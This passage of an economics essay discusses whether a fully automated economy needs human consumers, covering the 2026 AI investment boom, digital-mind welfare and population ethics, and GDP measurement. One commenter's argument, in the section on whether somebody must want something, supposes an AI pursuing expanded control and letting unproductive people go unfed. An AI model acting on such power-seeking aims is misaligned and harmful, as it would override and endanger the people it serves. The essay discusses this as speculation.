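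The gap between Binder's two countries would open more slowly in the first years after full automation, when both would still be short of machine tools. Both countries must already have the right industries.

A country also needs weapons to defend itself. Weapons can't be used to build factories, so making them slows growth just as consumption does. A country that planned to grow first and arm later might be attacked before it was armed, which limits how much military rivals can put into expansion.

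Rivalry needn't leave people poor. Today's living standard takes about four-fifths of present output. If people kept that standard while the economy grew a hundredfold, their consumption would fall to 0.8% of output, and a government could reinvest nearly all the rest without taking anything away from them. People would still consume, but their consumption would hardly affect the size of the economy. This seems much more likely than Alexander's version without any people.

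Companies also reinvest to win market share, but this is a weaker reason because market share is worth having only while there are buyers. Large projects, such as a Dyson sphere or a very large statue, can absorb any amount of output, but whoever wants them is an unusual kind of final consumer. The remaining possibility is that AI systems with their own aims would drive the reinvestment.

### Does somebody have to want something?

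*The Autofac Era*, a post named after a Philip K. Dick story about self-replicating factories, argues that the economy will keep serving human demand as long as AI remains a tool. It predicts that AI will be able to do almost all mental work within about three years, and almost all physical work a year or two later. Output would then double every one to three years. But a tool has no wants and loses nothing by being switched off, so people would still supply the goals and buy the products. Governments would pay everyone an income from public investments in companies, partly to maintain the number of customers.

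The post allows for a closed loop as an exception, either when AI has its own motivation or when tools keep making a product after nobody is left to use it. It gives AI with its own motivation about a 30% chance of arriving within five years, and expects human-driven demand to last only five to ten years.

One commenter thought an instrumental desire would be enough to drive this reinvestment, because an AI that wants to expand its control has a use for more factories whatever its final aim. Such an AI, the commenter argued, would rather spend resources on an arms race than on feeding people who produce little. The post's reply was that billions of people would be a serious enough threat to prevent this. The commenter expected AI weapons to remove that threat, and both agreed that this was where they differed.

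Another commenter quoted Alexander's passage about the battery company and replied that automating consumption takes away the reason for doing anything. The commenter added that when part of an economy has become completely self-serving in the past, it has collapsed, and that we call this a bubble, but left open whether an entire economy could survive as one.

The comparison with bubbles fits loops whose investors want their money back. A bubble bursts when people who expected to sell at a profit find that they can't. But the steel company and the robot company expect only each other's products, which they get every year. A lack of final consumers also wouldn't stop software that reinvests everything or a government in an arms race.

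A third commenter, FlorianH, argued that the economy doesn't need a mass of consumers. If the poor have no money, it makes palaces and rockets for the rich, and whatever the rich save goes into investment. The post's author replied that billions of people without an income might attack the machines, and that growth needs many consumers to justify the high cost of automation. In reply to the commenter who expected an arms race, the author wrote that a handful of people at the top would soon be as comfortable as they could be, and might then want only to see a number go up, which would lead to stagnation or a bubble. But an owner who enjoys watching her wealth grow has a reason to keep reinvesting, and the bubble can't burst as long as she never tries to sell. The rich might also compete for status or, as the post suggests, for followers who give their loyalty in return for an income.

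Korinek goes further than these commenters. In a lecture on transformative AI, he says the economy needs neither human workers nor human demand and could function perfectly well with only machines, though he doesn't think we want that. This fits his earlier model, in which both humans and machines absorb output. If machines absorb all of it, every product still has a user. Korinek is right that nothing in economics rules this out. But machines can bid for output only if they control property, so the economy would first have to pass from people to machines by one of the routes above.

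### The investment boom of 2026

Companies are already spending more on machines than people are paying to use them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year.

Some of the money circulates between suppliers and the customers they invest in. The chipmaker Nvidia owns shares in companies that buy its chips. Francis (2026), in *Is there an AI bubble?*, values these stakes at $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier and more than Nvidia's revenue for the whole quarter. Similarly, the economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, notes that Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic and invested $8 billion in the company in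 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion this year.

These circles are less like Alexander's loop than they seem. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, and those chips cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but the money was its own. It has exchanged chips that cost $4 billion for shares that are worth something only if the AI company eventually finds customers. As Baker puts it, "paying customers to buy your stuff is not profitable". In the steel and robot loop, by contrast, each company gets back more of what it needs than it put in.

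The boom also needs much more revenue than it has. Francis puts Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, at $895 billion. About half of that is due before the end of 2030, or around $110 billion a year. The company's latest quarterly revenue was $17 billion, which is $68 billion a year at the same rate. Francis also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the whole industry's build-out needs AI sales of $6 trillion a year by 2031, of which today's uses could supply at most $1.8 trillion.

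*The Economics of AI Scale*, by the investment firm PIMCO, does a similar calculation from the number of users and concludes that the industry is counting on either more than half the world's population or a large share of non-human users, such as AI agents. At $20 a month each, 4.9 billion users would pay about $1.2 trillion a year. For now, a person or a company pays for every agent and expects something in return, so non-human users do not yet form a closed loop.

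There are real customers. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses, although some cloud sales are to AI companies that are spending investors' money.

Debt makes the boom depend even more on paying customers. Eren (2026), in *Building AI on credit*, finds that long-term borrowing and complex off-balance-sheet deals finance a rising share of the construction. Unlike dividends, which a company can postpone indefinitely, loans must be repaid by a fixed date. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, therefore think the boom can last only if AI companies meet high expectations for their earnings.

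The boom is most like a closed loop in the rivalry between firms. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models it as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue. Each firm invests more than is good for society because part of the gain it hopes for would come from its rivals. The same logic drives Binder's two countries, but the firms are competing for customers' money and would have no reason to continue without it.

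Data centers can't yet build more data centers, so much of the money invested in them goes to people who make chips, pour concrete and lay cables, and who spend their wages on ordinary goods. This could change as automation advances. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) warns that automation diverts income from workers, who would have spent it on goods and services, into further AI investment, so consumer spending could fall while the capacity to produce grows. Investors who wanted paying customers would then have to cut back, and only those with another reason to build, such as a government that feared falling behind, would continue.

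A crash wouldn't destroy the equipment that investors paid for during the boom. In a model by the economist Caballero, share prices rise too high and later fall, but the equipment remains and raises wages. Similarly, the data centers of 2026 could outlast the companies that ordered them and be used by whoever buys them next.

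## Whether output without human consumers has value

Output can have value in three senses. It can have a price, because somebody gives something in exchange for it. It can serve somebody's purpose, such as a government's wish to outgrow a rival. Or it can make some being's life better.

Output can have a price and serve a purpose without making anyone's life better. Suppose a steel company and a robot company sell only to each other. A robot has a price because the steel company can use it to make steel, even if no person ever uses the robot or the steel. If a government then takes over both companies and reinvests all their profits to get ahead of a neighboring country, the robots also serve a purpose, but nobody eats better, lives longer or has more fun because of them.

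Rivals have even competed by wasting what they own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, mentions potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, where Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth. That wealth served a purpose in their rivalry, though nobody could use it afterwards.

Whether output improves a life or only serves a purpose depends partly on what makes a life go well. Some philosophers think a life goes well when one gets what one wants. Shulman and Bostrom point out that somebody could then design a digital mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone press a certain red button once. If the steel company's software wanted more steel in this minimal sense, every extra tonne would make it better off. Many philosophers avoid this result by excluding unreasonable wants, or by counting only wants that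 come with feelings such as joy or stress. Most people who debate digital minds assume that only a conscious being has a life that can go well or badly.

An economy with fixed output is a good test of what each of them values, because growth can't provide both more minds and richer minds. Suppose it produces 2,000 units a year and has no land or energy left to produce more. A hundred humans consume 4 units each, or 400 in all, and digital minds consume the other 1,600. Each digital mind needs 1 unit for upkeep and spends the rest of its income on itself. Their number then doubles four times, from 100 to 1,600, without adding to output, so each mind's income falls from 16 units to 1.

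### A rich economy with nobody to benefit

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes how an economy could grow rich with no one left to enjoy the wealth. Uploads begin by replacing their own skills with rented modules. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to run its life. Uploads that keep their whole minds are less efficient and lose business to the others. In the end the economy consists of specialized modules and vast colonies of modules, and possibly none of them is conscious.

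Bostrom notes that companies and states are complex things that matter to us only because they serve people, and that we close them down without guilt when they don't. An economy made up entirely of such things could be enormously wealthy, but "there would be nobody there to benefit from it". He objects to a world without any minds that matter, but not to machines replacing humans, since he thinks a mind on silicon can matter as much as one made of neurons.

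He returned to this worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading guide to the book, he argues that artificial minds may stop being conscious in the long run if consciousness doesn't help them earn wages.

If the digital minds in the test economy aren't conscious, doubling their number benefits nobody and reduces what the humans could have. The first hundred minds could do all the work for 100 units of upkeep, leaving 1,900 units for the humans, or 19 each. Once there are 1,600 minds, upkeep takes 1,600 units, and the humans can have at most 4 each unless some of the minds are shut down.

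Bostrom accepts that unconscious robots, even ones that own property, could still be good for conscious beings if they increased total output enough. If the humans could produce only 200 units without digital minds, they would be better off with a fifth of 2,000, which is 400.

He argues only that we have no good reason to rule this future out, not that it will happen. Much depends on whether a mind can do all human work without being conscious, which nobody knows. Tom West, a reader of Caplan's review, suggested on Econlib (2016) that engineers would keep an em's intellect and remove its self-awareness. Hanson answered that we know of no part they could cut out to do this while leaving the rest working. West replied that people who could emulate brains would have endless subjects to experiment on. That makes them likely to find such a part if there is one, but it may not exist.

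### Whether em lives count

Caplan values only the output that reaches humans. In his review of Hanson's book on Econlib, he asks why "mere simulations" would be conscious at all, and adds that if they are, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". For him, the doublings in the test economy are harmless as long as the humans keep their 400 units, though he would presumably prefer the humans to stop at a hundred minds and take the other 1,500 units themselves.

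He gives no argument there that simulations can't be conscious. Hanson wrote in 1994 that an upload must act as if it feels, because it acts like the original person, and that many people will therefore believe it does. That explains the belief but doesn't show that it's true. An upload's behavior is still better evidence of consciousness than a trained AI's, since an upload also copies the organization of a brain that we know to be conscious, while an AI could have learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

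In 2026, AI companies publicly disagree about whether trained AI may have welfare. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

People who are unsure whether digital minds are conscious still need to count them. If there is a one in ten chance that all 1,600 digital minds are conscious, the expected number of conscious ones is 160, more than the number of humans.

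In June 2016, to find out how much Hanson cared about humans, Caplan asked him on Econlib (2016) to rate three situations from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise: the Earth as it is, the age of em, and an age of em in which humans die out within a year. Hanson rated them 2, 5 and 4.9. Appalled, Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that "an infinite population of ems would not mitigate" it.

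Hanson replied that a fall from 5 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the future as a whole is hugely valuable. He also mocked the idea that only creatures made of oxygen atoms can matter morally.

The ratings are weaker evidence about the value of em lives than they seem. Hanson took the question about today's Earth to mean a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out. He rated the age of em higher partly because it gives civilization a decent chance of lasting. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he worries mostly about whether the universe will ever fill with life, and less about the quality of that life. Someone could share that concern and still think a poor em's life is not worth much.

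A reader named Jared asked how bad it would be if everyone in the world woke up tomorrow running on a computer, mentally unchanged, with robot bodies available at negligible cost. Anyone who thinks only biological humans matter has to call this extinction. Someone who doubts that simulations are conscious would also call it extinction, but for the much stronger reason that nobody would be conscious anymore.

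### Whether em lives are worth living

If ems are conscious, their upkeep is not only a cost of production, because it also keeps somebody alive. Whether that is a benefit depends on what life is like on very little income. Suppose a digital mind's welfare is the square root of its income minus a constant:

welfare = √income − c

An income of 1 is just enough for upkeep. A life at that income is good if c is 0, neither good nor bad if c is 1, and worse than no life at all if c is 2. The last three columns show the total welfare of all the digital minds.

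| Digital minds | Income of each | Total if life at bare upkeep is bad | Total if it is neutral | Total if it is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| 200 | 8 | 166 | 366 | 566 |
| 400 | 4 | 0 | 400 | 800 |
| 800 | 2 | −469 | 331 | 1,131 |
| 1,600 | 1 | −1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |

If life at bare upkeep is good, each doubling raises total welfare even though every mind gets poorer. If it is neutral, total welfare rises for two doublings and then falls. If it is bad, even the first doubling lowers total welfare. Hanson and Caplan could agree that ems are conscious and still disagree about whether copying them is good.

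Hanson thinks most em lives would be worth living. His book's website says that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em", and he expects ems to have no hunger, pain or sickness unless they want them. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, he added that their surroundings would look luxurious to us. Another commenter objected that competition would eliminate any em distracted from work by these comforts. Hanson agreed that the surroundings couldn't be too distracting, but thought they could still be luxurious.

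Hanson also relies on consent. Because uploads choose whether to make copies, he concludes that the highly copied prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children. Their choice is reasonable evidence about the first few copies, but it becomes weaker evidence as the population grows, because lenders and employers favor uploads who value life however hard it is. A mind's willingness to exist may then reflect only what its makers selected for.

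Consent also doesn't account for the effect on everyone else. In the test economy, whatever a new copy earns comes out of other minds' incomes. A mind that copies itself bears only a small part of this loss, so every mind could choose to make copies and regret the result.

Bostrom is more cautious about how ems would feel. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, he warns against judging this by asking whether we would be happy to work constantly and never see our families again. How people feel at work today is somewhat better evidence. The reading guide lists his other considerations, which don't settle the question: selection would favor people who like work, happiness may or may not make a worker more productive, and ems would escape some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury. In his 2004 paper, he imagines conscious workers who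 do nothing but drab, repetitive tasks to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Even knowing how an hour of an em's work feels might not tell us whether that hour is better than nothing. A reader of Hanson's blog said he would gladly be unconscious for a dull flight, but would rather sit through it than die before takeoff. So wanting to be unconscious for an hour doesn't prove that the hour is worse than nothing.

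Short lives raise a further difficulty. If copies work for eight hours and then end, a computer that runs one after another ends 1,095 of them a year, and doubling the number of computers would double the number of deaths. Hanson thinks ems would come to see ending this way as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if death is bad in itself, or if it is unfair to die young when others live long, these deaths would count heavily against the value of the population's enjoyment.

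Most people judge the distant future differently. In *Choices*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a survey on possible futures for 2050. People cared mainly about how honest, warm and friendly future people would be, and little about their numbers, pleasure or wealth. By that standard, doublings in output would matter only if they made the minds less honest, warm or friendly.

### Minds that gain more from the same resources

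Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind could be one because it needs few resources to run. If the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, as in their example, the energy that supports one human could support 120 digital minds.

Digital minds could also enjoy more. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having young, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Boredom and satiation also limit our pleasures. Engineers could design minds without these limits, whose greatest pleasures were as intense as our worst pains. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* warns that such control could also be used to harm digital people, because whoever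 owns the server could decide everything they experience.

Even if such minds existed, doubling their number wouldn't be valuable in itself. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper mixes up two claims, that one digital mind could outweigh a human and that a large number of them could do so together. The objection is fair. In the test economy, the 1,600th mind gets no more enjoyment from a unit of output than the first. Fast copying, which the original paper lists as an advantage, only adds more consumers.

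A mind could also use its income to run faster. Hanson estimates that running a mind twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware, at least up to speeds well above human ones. If each of the original hundred minds used its 16 units to run sixteen times as fast, together they would experience as many years of life as 1,600 minds at normal speed, without creating anybody new. This matters to people who think morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson that Shulman and Bostrom quote. On a strict version of this view, creating a mind does not benefit that mind, so copying is bad if it makes the existing minds poorer. The slogan is harder to apply if an exact copy is the same person running twice, a possibility Shulman and Bostrom leave open.

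They think most people would reject the strict version because it gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. It also stops helping once the new minds exist, since everyone then has the same kind of claim. A simple utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible, would have to give all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish unless humans were still useful.

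Even an ordinary welfare policy could have this effect. Suppose the government of the test economy shares output equally among everyone, human or digital. With a hundred digital minds, everyone gets 10 units. With 1,600, everyone gets about 1.2, which is enough for a digital mind but not for a human, who needs 2 to survive. Shulman and Bostrom think the only ways to avoid this are to favor humans or to restrict copying. They find restrictions acceptable if we would accept similar limits on our own reproduction, and they suspect we would. If a machine could turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes, governments would soon limit its use.

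"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would get almost everything she wants, and humans would still do extremely well because the economy would be so much larger than today's. But the bargain depends on that growth. In the test economy of 2,000 units, 0.01% is 0.2 units for a hundred people, who would all starve. Starting from today's size, an economy would have to double more than thirteen times before 0.01% of it equaled today's entire output. That would take a little over a year with monthly doubling and about 13 years with yearly doubling. Humans would be unwise to accept such a small share before then.

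### The Repugnant Conclusion

If a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare, then for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, there must be some much larger population whose existence would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this problem in population ethics the Repugnant Conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) gives his original wording. Copying makes the problem less hypothetical, since a digital population could become that large very quickly.

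In the table's column where life at bare upkeep is neutral, a hundred minds with 16 units each have a total welfare of 300. A mind with 1.21 units has a welfare of only 0.1, but slightly more than 3,000 such minds would have a higher total. They would need about 3,630 units, more than twice what the digital minds now receive, so the choice between these populations doesn't arise if output is fixed. If output doubled every month, it could arise within two months.

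Even then, someone who wanted the highest total wouldn't choose the 3,000 poor minds. With the same 3,630 units, about 900 minds with 4 units each would have a total welfare of about 900, three times that of the poor minds. Every mind needs upkeep before it can enjoy anything, so it's wasteful to fill the world with minds that get little more than their upkeep. The Repugnant Conclusion is a comparison between two populations, and the lower-quality one can rank higher without being the best use of the resources.

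One argument for the Repugnant Conclusion starts with a happy population and adds people whose lives are just worth living, without affecting anyone else. This doesn't seem to make things worse. The next step makes everyone equally well off and raises total welfare a little, which seems to make things better. Repeating both steps enough times leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living. Bayesian Investor Blog's *Turning the Repugnant Conclusion into Utopia* (2009) points out that the argument fails if new minds make existing ones worse off, as they do when a shortage of matter limits everyone. This happens in the test economy, where the first doubling halves every digital mind's income.

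The post also suggests that the conclusion seems repugnant because evolution made us suffer when we have few resources. A civilization that designed its own minds could make them happy with very little. It would then fall in the right-hand column of the table, where a population of 1,600 has the highest total and every life is good. A little of the conflict would remain, because each mind would still be happier with more income. Designing minds to gain nothing from extra income would remove the rest.

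Other replies reject simply adding up welfare. If only average welfare matters, every doubling in the table is bad. But then it would also be bad to create a mind with an excellent life if existing minds were even happier. Another approach counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some critical level. Setting that level at 1 makes the neutral column bad, so copying would do harm even though every copy was glad to be alive.

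Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note formal proofs that avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires giving up some other plausible principle. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the conclusion, offers four lines of argument for it, and thinks the opposing intuition is unreliable. That is plausible, since nobody can picture the difference between ten billion lives and ten trillion. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers with different views agree that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the conclusion. So the conclusion alone is not a decisive objection to valuing a large em population. Doubts about whether ems are conscious and whether they enjoy their lives are more serious.

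*Thoughts on the Repugnant Conclusion* questions the picture of vast numbers working to support still more workers, arguing that the minds that create wealth needn't be the ones whose lives give it value. Unconscious machines could do the work and conscious minds could enjoy the results, which would make Bostrom's unconscious workers useful instead of disastrous. In the test economy, a hundred unconscious workers would use 100 units, leaving 1,500 for 375 minds of leisure with 4 units each. In the neutral column, their total welfare would be 375, compared with 400 for a population that does its own work. The total is slightly lower because 100 units go to workers who can't enjoy them, but no conscious mind has to work.

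## How growth models and GDP would record this output

Growth models and official statistics both reduce everything an economy produces to a single number, without separating output that improves lives from output that doesn't. They do this in different ways, so two people who expect output to double every year may be forecasting different things.

### One good for every purpose

Most growth models have a single good that its owner can either consume or invest, as a farmer can eat corn or plant it. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that nearly all the models in their review implicitly give capital and consumer goods the same production function. Such a model can show how output is split between consumption and investment, but not what the output is. In these models, owners who stop investing can consume everything the economy makes.

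Suppose instead that an economy makes only robots and restaurant meals. Robots build the robots, and the number they build doubles every year. Human cooks prepare the meals, and the number they prepare grows by 1% a year. At the start, the economy spends 80 on meals and 20 on robots.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | 80 | 81 | 84 | 88 |
| Robots built | 20 | 40 | 640 | 20,480 |
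| Output in a one-good model | 100 | 121 | 724 | 20,568 |
| Real GDP | 100 | 116 | 213 | 455 |

In a one-good model, a robot that starts out worth one meal keeps that value. Output therefore grows 206-fold in ten years, and by then it is doubling every year. The model also implies that owners who stopped investing could consume 20,568 units. In the economy described here, they would get only 88 units of meals, and many robots would be idle.

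Hanson's 2001 model is a partial exception, because it lets computers get cheaper relative to everything else. But all other output in the model is still a single good, so it can't answer Woolsey's question about what ems would produce.

### GDP as a weighted average

The last row of the table grows more slowly because real GDP takes account of falling prices. Its growth rate is the average growth of all final goods, weighted by their shares of spending:

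g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …

Here σ is a good's share of spending, and g with a number is the growth in its quantity. If a good accounts for 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to GDP.

In the table, the price of robots falls by about half each year, so they stay at 20% of spending. At last year's prices, GDP grows by 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 1% = 20.8%. At this year's prices, last year's robots are worth less, so GDP grows by only 12.1%. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) explains that American statisticians do both calculations and take the geometric average, which here is 16.4%. They then compound the yearly growth rates to get the level of real GDP.

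In the same economy, therefore, robot production doubles every year, real GDP every four and a half years and meals every 70 years. If an arms race raised the robots' share of spending to 80%, GDP would grow by 74% a year, while the number of meals would still grow by only 1% a year.

### When the average works

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) sets out conditions under which real GDP is a good measure of what people gain from consumption. Everyone must have the same, unchanging preferences, and these must be homothetic, which means that people facing the same prices divide their spending in the same way however rich they are. If a poor person spends a tenth of her income on shoes, so does a billionaire. Under these conditions, more real consumption always means that people are better off, regardless of the order in which goods became plentiful.

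The last condition is clearly false, since a starving person spends a much larger share of income on food than a billionaire does. The order in which goods double therefore affects GDP. Suppose people spend half their money on food and half on concerts. If the amount of food gradually doubles, they have nearly enough, and food's share of spending falls to 20%. If the number of concerts doubles, the shares don't change. A gradual doubling multiplies GDP by 2 raised to the power of the good's average share during the doubling, so doubling concerts while their share is 50% multiplies GDP by 1.41.

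| | First doubling | Second doubling | Total rise in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food first, then concerts | × 1.27 | × 1.74 | × 2.22 |
| Concerts first, then food | × 1.41 | × 1.27 | × 1.80 |

Both economies start with the same output and end with exactly twice as much of everything. GDP more than doubles in one and less than doubles in the other, because concerts get more weight in GDP once people have enough food.

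Trammell gave a more extreme version in an interview with Anson Ho of Epoch AI. He imagined a second United States, identical to the real one in 1950 and again in 2025, but with the iPhone arriving in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. He said that measured growth over the 75 years could be any number, given the right sequence of events in between, and concluded that real GDP isn't really a quantity. Ho answered that physicists call work a quantity, though it also depends on the path taken. Ho is right that a quantity can depend on the path, but a forecaster who predicts only the economy's final state still can't say what its real GDP will be.

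### Food and string quartets

New goods can lower GDP growth while making people better off. In Trammell's main example, an economy produces only food, and the amount grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose number grows by 1% a year once they are established. There is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy either good, so as food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music. GDP growth is 3% when quartets take half of all spending and 1.4% when they take 90%, and it eventually approaches 1%. People still have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and they have music as well.

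If the quartets later disappear, people have the same food they would have had if nobody had invented the quartets. But GDP is lower than it would have been in that case, because the years of slow growth stay in the record and the loss of the music reduces GDP further.

New goods may grow slowly at first. If the number of researchers is fixed, each new good leaves fewer of them to improve the others. If all of them working on one good could raise its productivity by 5% a year, splitting them evenly among five goods would raise each good's productivity by 1% a year. Producers also learn by making things, and at first they make few of any new good.

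GDP growth could stay constant while production of one good after another explodes. Trammell has a model in which each good gets easier to make at an accelerating pace until it is free. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are already free, and people spend their money on new books instead of acquiring millions of copies. As a good in the model approaches the date when it becomes free, its quantity grows faster and its share of spending shrinks. The two effects cancel exactly, so GDP grows by 400% a year forever. This rate depends only on how quickly goods become free, and it would be 4% if the sequence took a hundred times as long.

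This differs from the cost disease described earlier, in which spending shifts to work that machines can't do. Here machines can do everything, but people keep shifting their spending to goods that are still scarce.

### GDP after full automation

Trammell made this argument earlier, in a 2025 example that starts with one good, whose output grows by 2% a year. In year 0, a breakthrough automates all production and introduces a second good. People still value the old good, but each doubling of its quantity adds only the same benefit, while every unit of the new good is worth as much as the last. All extra capacity therefore goes into the new good.

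| | What happens to production | GDP growth | GDP growth if the new good had never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | Only the old good exists | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | Productivity rises by 30% a year for both | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | The old good doubles yearly and the new one stops growing | 1.5% | 100% |

After 14 years of continuous growth at 30%, the economy makes 66 units of the new good for every unit of the old. The old good then accounts for only 1/67 of spending, so doubling its output each year adds 1.5% to GDP. GDP growth is slower than before automation, even though everyone prefers the new economy to the old one.

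The example proves that slow GDP growth is compatible with full automation, but it assumes that production of the new good stops growing. If robots make the new good and the number of robots doubles every year, something else has to limit production, such as a scarce material or a long series of experiments that must be run one after another. GDP growth would stay low only if new goods kept running into such limits. In the interview, Trammell thought that measured growth might stay modest for a while as the world became unrecognizable, but that it would be "pretty weird" if this lasted indefinitely.

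Trammell also takes the case for explosive GDP growth seriously. With homothetic preferences, GDP growth after full automation would depend mainly on how fast robots can build robots. He uses the octopus, which can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, as a lower bound on what physics allows. If everything is automated, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth peaks at less than ten times today's rate and a one-in-four chance that it peaks at more than a trillion times today's rate. His range may be so wide because octopuses, like the fast-breeding organisms in Shulman's argument, are a weak guide to how fast factories could multiply.

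He sees a further chance of about one in three that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts or the human touch, permanently holds GDP back first. Overall, he gives even odds that GDP growth never rises more than tenfold. His odds are close to Erdil and Besiroglu's, but part of his doubt is about GDP as a measure, and in some of the futures where he expects GDP to grow slowly, people still become vastly richer.

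Conversely, if beach rentals and human services were all that held growth down, a government could make GDP explode by banning them. Spending would shift to goods that robots make in ever larger amounts, and people would lose things they liked. An economy that reinvested everything to outgrow a rival would also have explosive GDP growth, since GDP includes investment.

### Exponential GDP from a steady trickle of new goods

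Horii uses the same accounting to explain why growth has been so steady. In his theory, inventors introduce a constant number of new goods each year. Each good gets cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and very old goods take only a limited share of spending. These conditions are enough for real GDP to grow exponentially, even if the quantity, quality and variety of goods do not.

Suppose a new product appears every ten years. Each takes 10% of spending for a decade while its quantity grows by 30% a year, and then its sales level off. Nothing else grows. GDP rises by 0.1 × 30% = 3% a year, and after a century it is 19 times as large. People have gained ten new products by then, and none of them grew for more than ten years.

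The 19-fold increase represents a real gain. Horii asks whether anyone today would agree to live 200 years ago in return for an arbitrarily large income. Someone who refuses has gained more from new goods than any income could have provided back then. In his main model, real GDP tends to understate this gain because it captures only part of the benefit of new goods.

The theory makes past GDP growth a weaker guide to future physical growth. An economy that adds one product per decade can keep doubling its GDP for centuries without using much more steel or energy. Binder's machine economy can't keep doubling for that long, because it would soon run out of land for solar panels.

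### What to measure instead

Trammell accepts that life is nearly always better in countries with higher GDP and, within a country, in years, decades and centuries with higher GDP. But he disputes that one possible future must be better than another because its GDP grows faster. He also thinks GDP growth may be a fair measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, if people give things attention roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

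Some proposals would improve GDP without solving the problem of changing wants. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) uses choice experiments to estimate what free or new products such as Facebook and smartphone cameras are worth to people. This would count benefits that official statistics now miss. But Trammell points out that even with perfect surveys, no single number can be a consistent measure when people change how they divide their spending as they get richer.

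Weighting every good by its price in a fixed year would be worse. If the oceans turned into orange juice, GDP at last year's prices would be enormous, even though people would gain little more than free juice.

Binder doesn't convert his results into GDP. He expects an industrial explosion to change prices so much that the conversion would mean little, and he argues that military power, jobs and material abundance depend on how much gets built, not on its price. Physical output suits his question but is a poor measure of welfare, since a country could double its output of artillery shells without necessarily making its people better off.

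Trammell suggests choosing a measure for each purpose, such as energy use for how quickly a civilization is consuming its resources. In the interview he also described a measure of how close an industry is to running without people. It traces each dollar spent on a product back through the supply chain to calculate the shares that end up with owners of capital and with workers. If the owners' share reached 100%, production could continue even if everybody died. For American semiconductors, the owners' share is about half and has hardly changed. The loop of steel and robot companies would score 100%, although GDP would not distinguish it from an ordinary investment boom.

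### An AI economy that doubles every ten or eleven weeks

American AI already grows at an explosive rate on some measures. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) treat it as a separate island that imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services and invests in new models. They estimate that in 2025 it produced $164 billion of services and $110 billion of model training. Subtracting $23 billion for electricity and labour gives an "AI GDP" of about $250 billion, close to the revenue of American passenger airlines.

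| AI in the United States, 2025 | Growth in the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI GDP in dollars | 145% | 9 months |
| Computing capacity used | 214% | 7 months |
| AI GDP adjusted for quality | 2,658% | 2.5 months |

The last row is so high because AI of a given quality gets cheaper quickly. Korinek and McKelvey track the lowest price of a model at each level of performance on standard tests. That price, per unit of text, falls by about 97% a year. But models give longer answers each year, so the cost of getting the same work done falls by only 94%. A dollar therefore buys about 16 times as much work as it did a year earlier.

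Sixteen times as much AI isn't worth 16 times as much to most customers. A firm that paid $20 for a translation last year could now get it for $1.25. It saves $18.75 but may have no use for 15 more translations. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. Their estimates also rest on rough assumptions, such as an equal split of computing between training models and running them.

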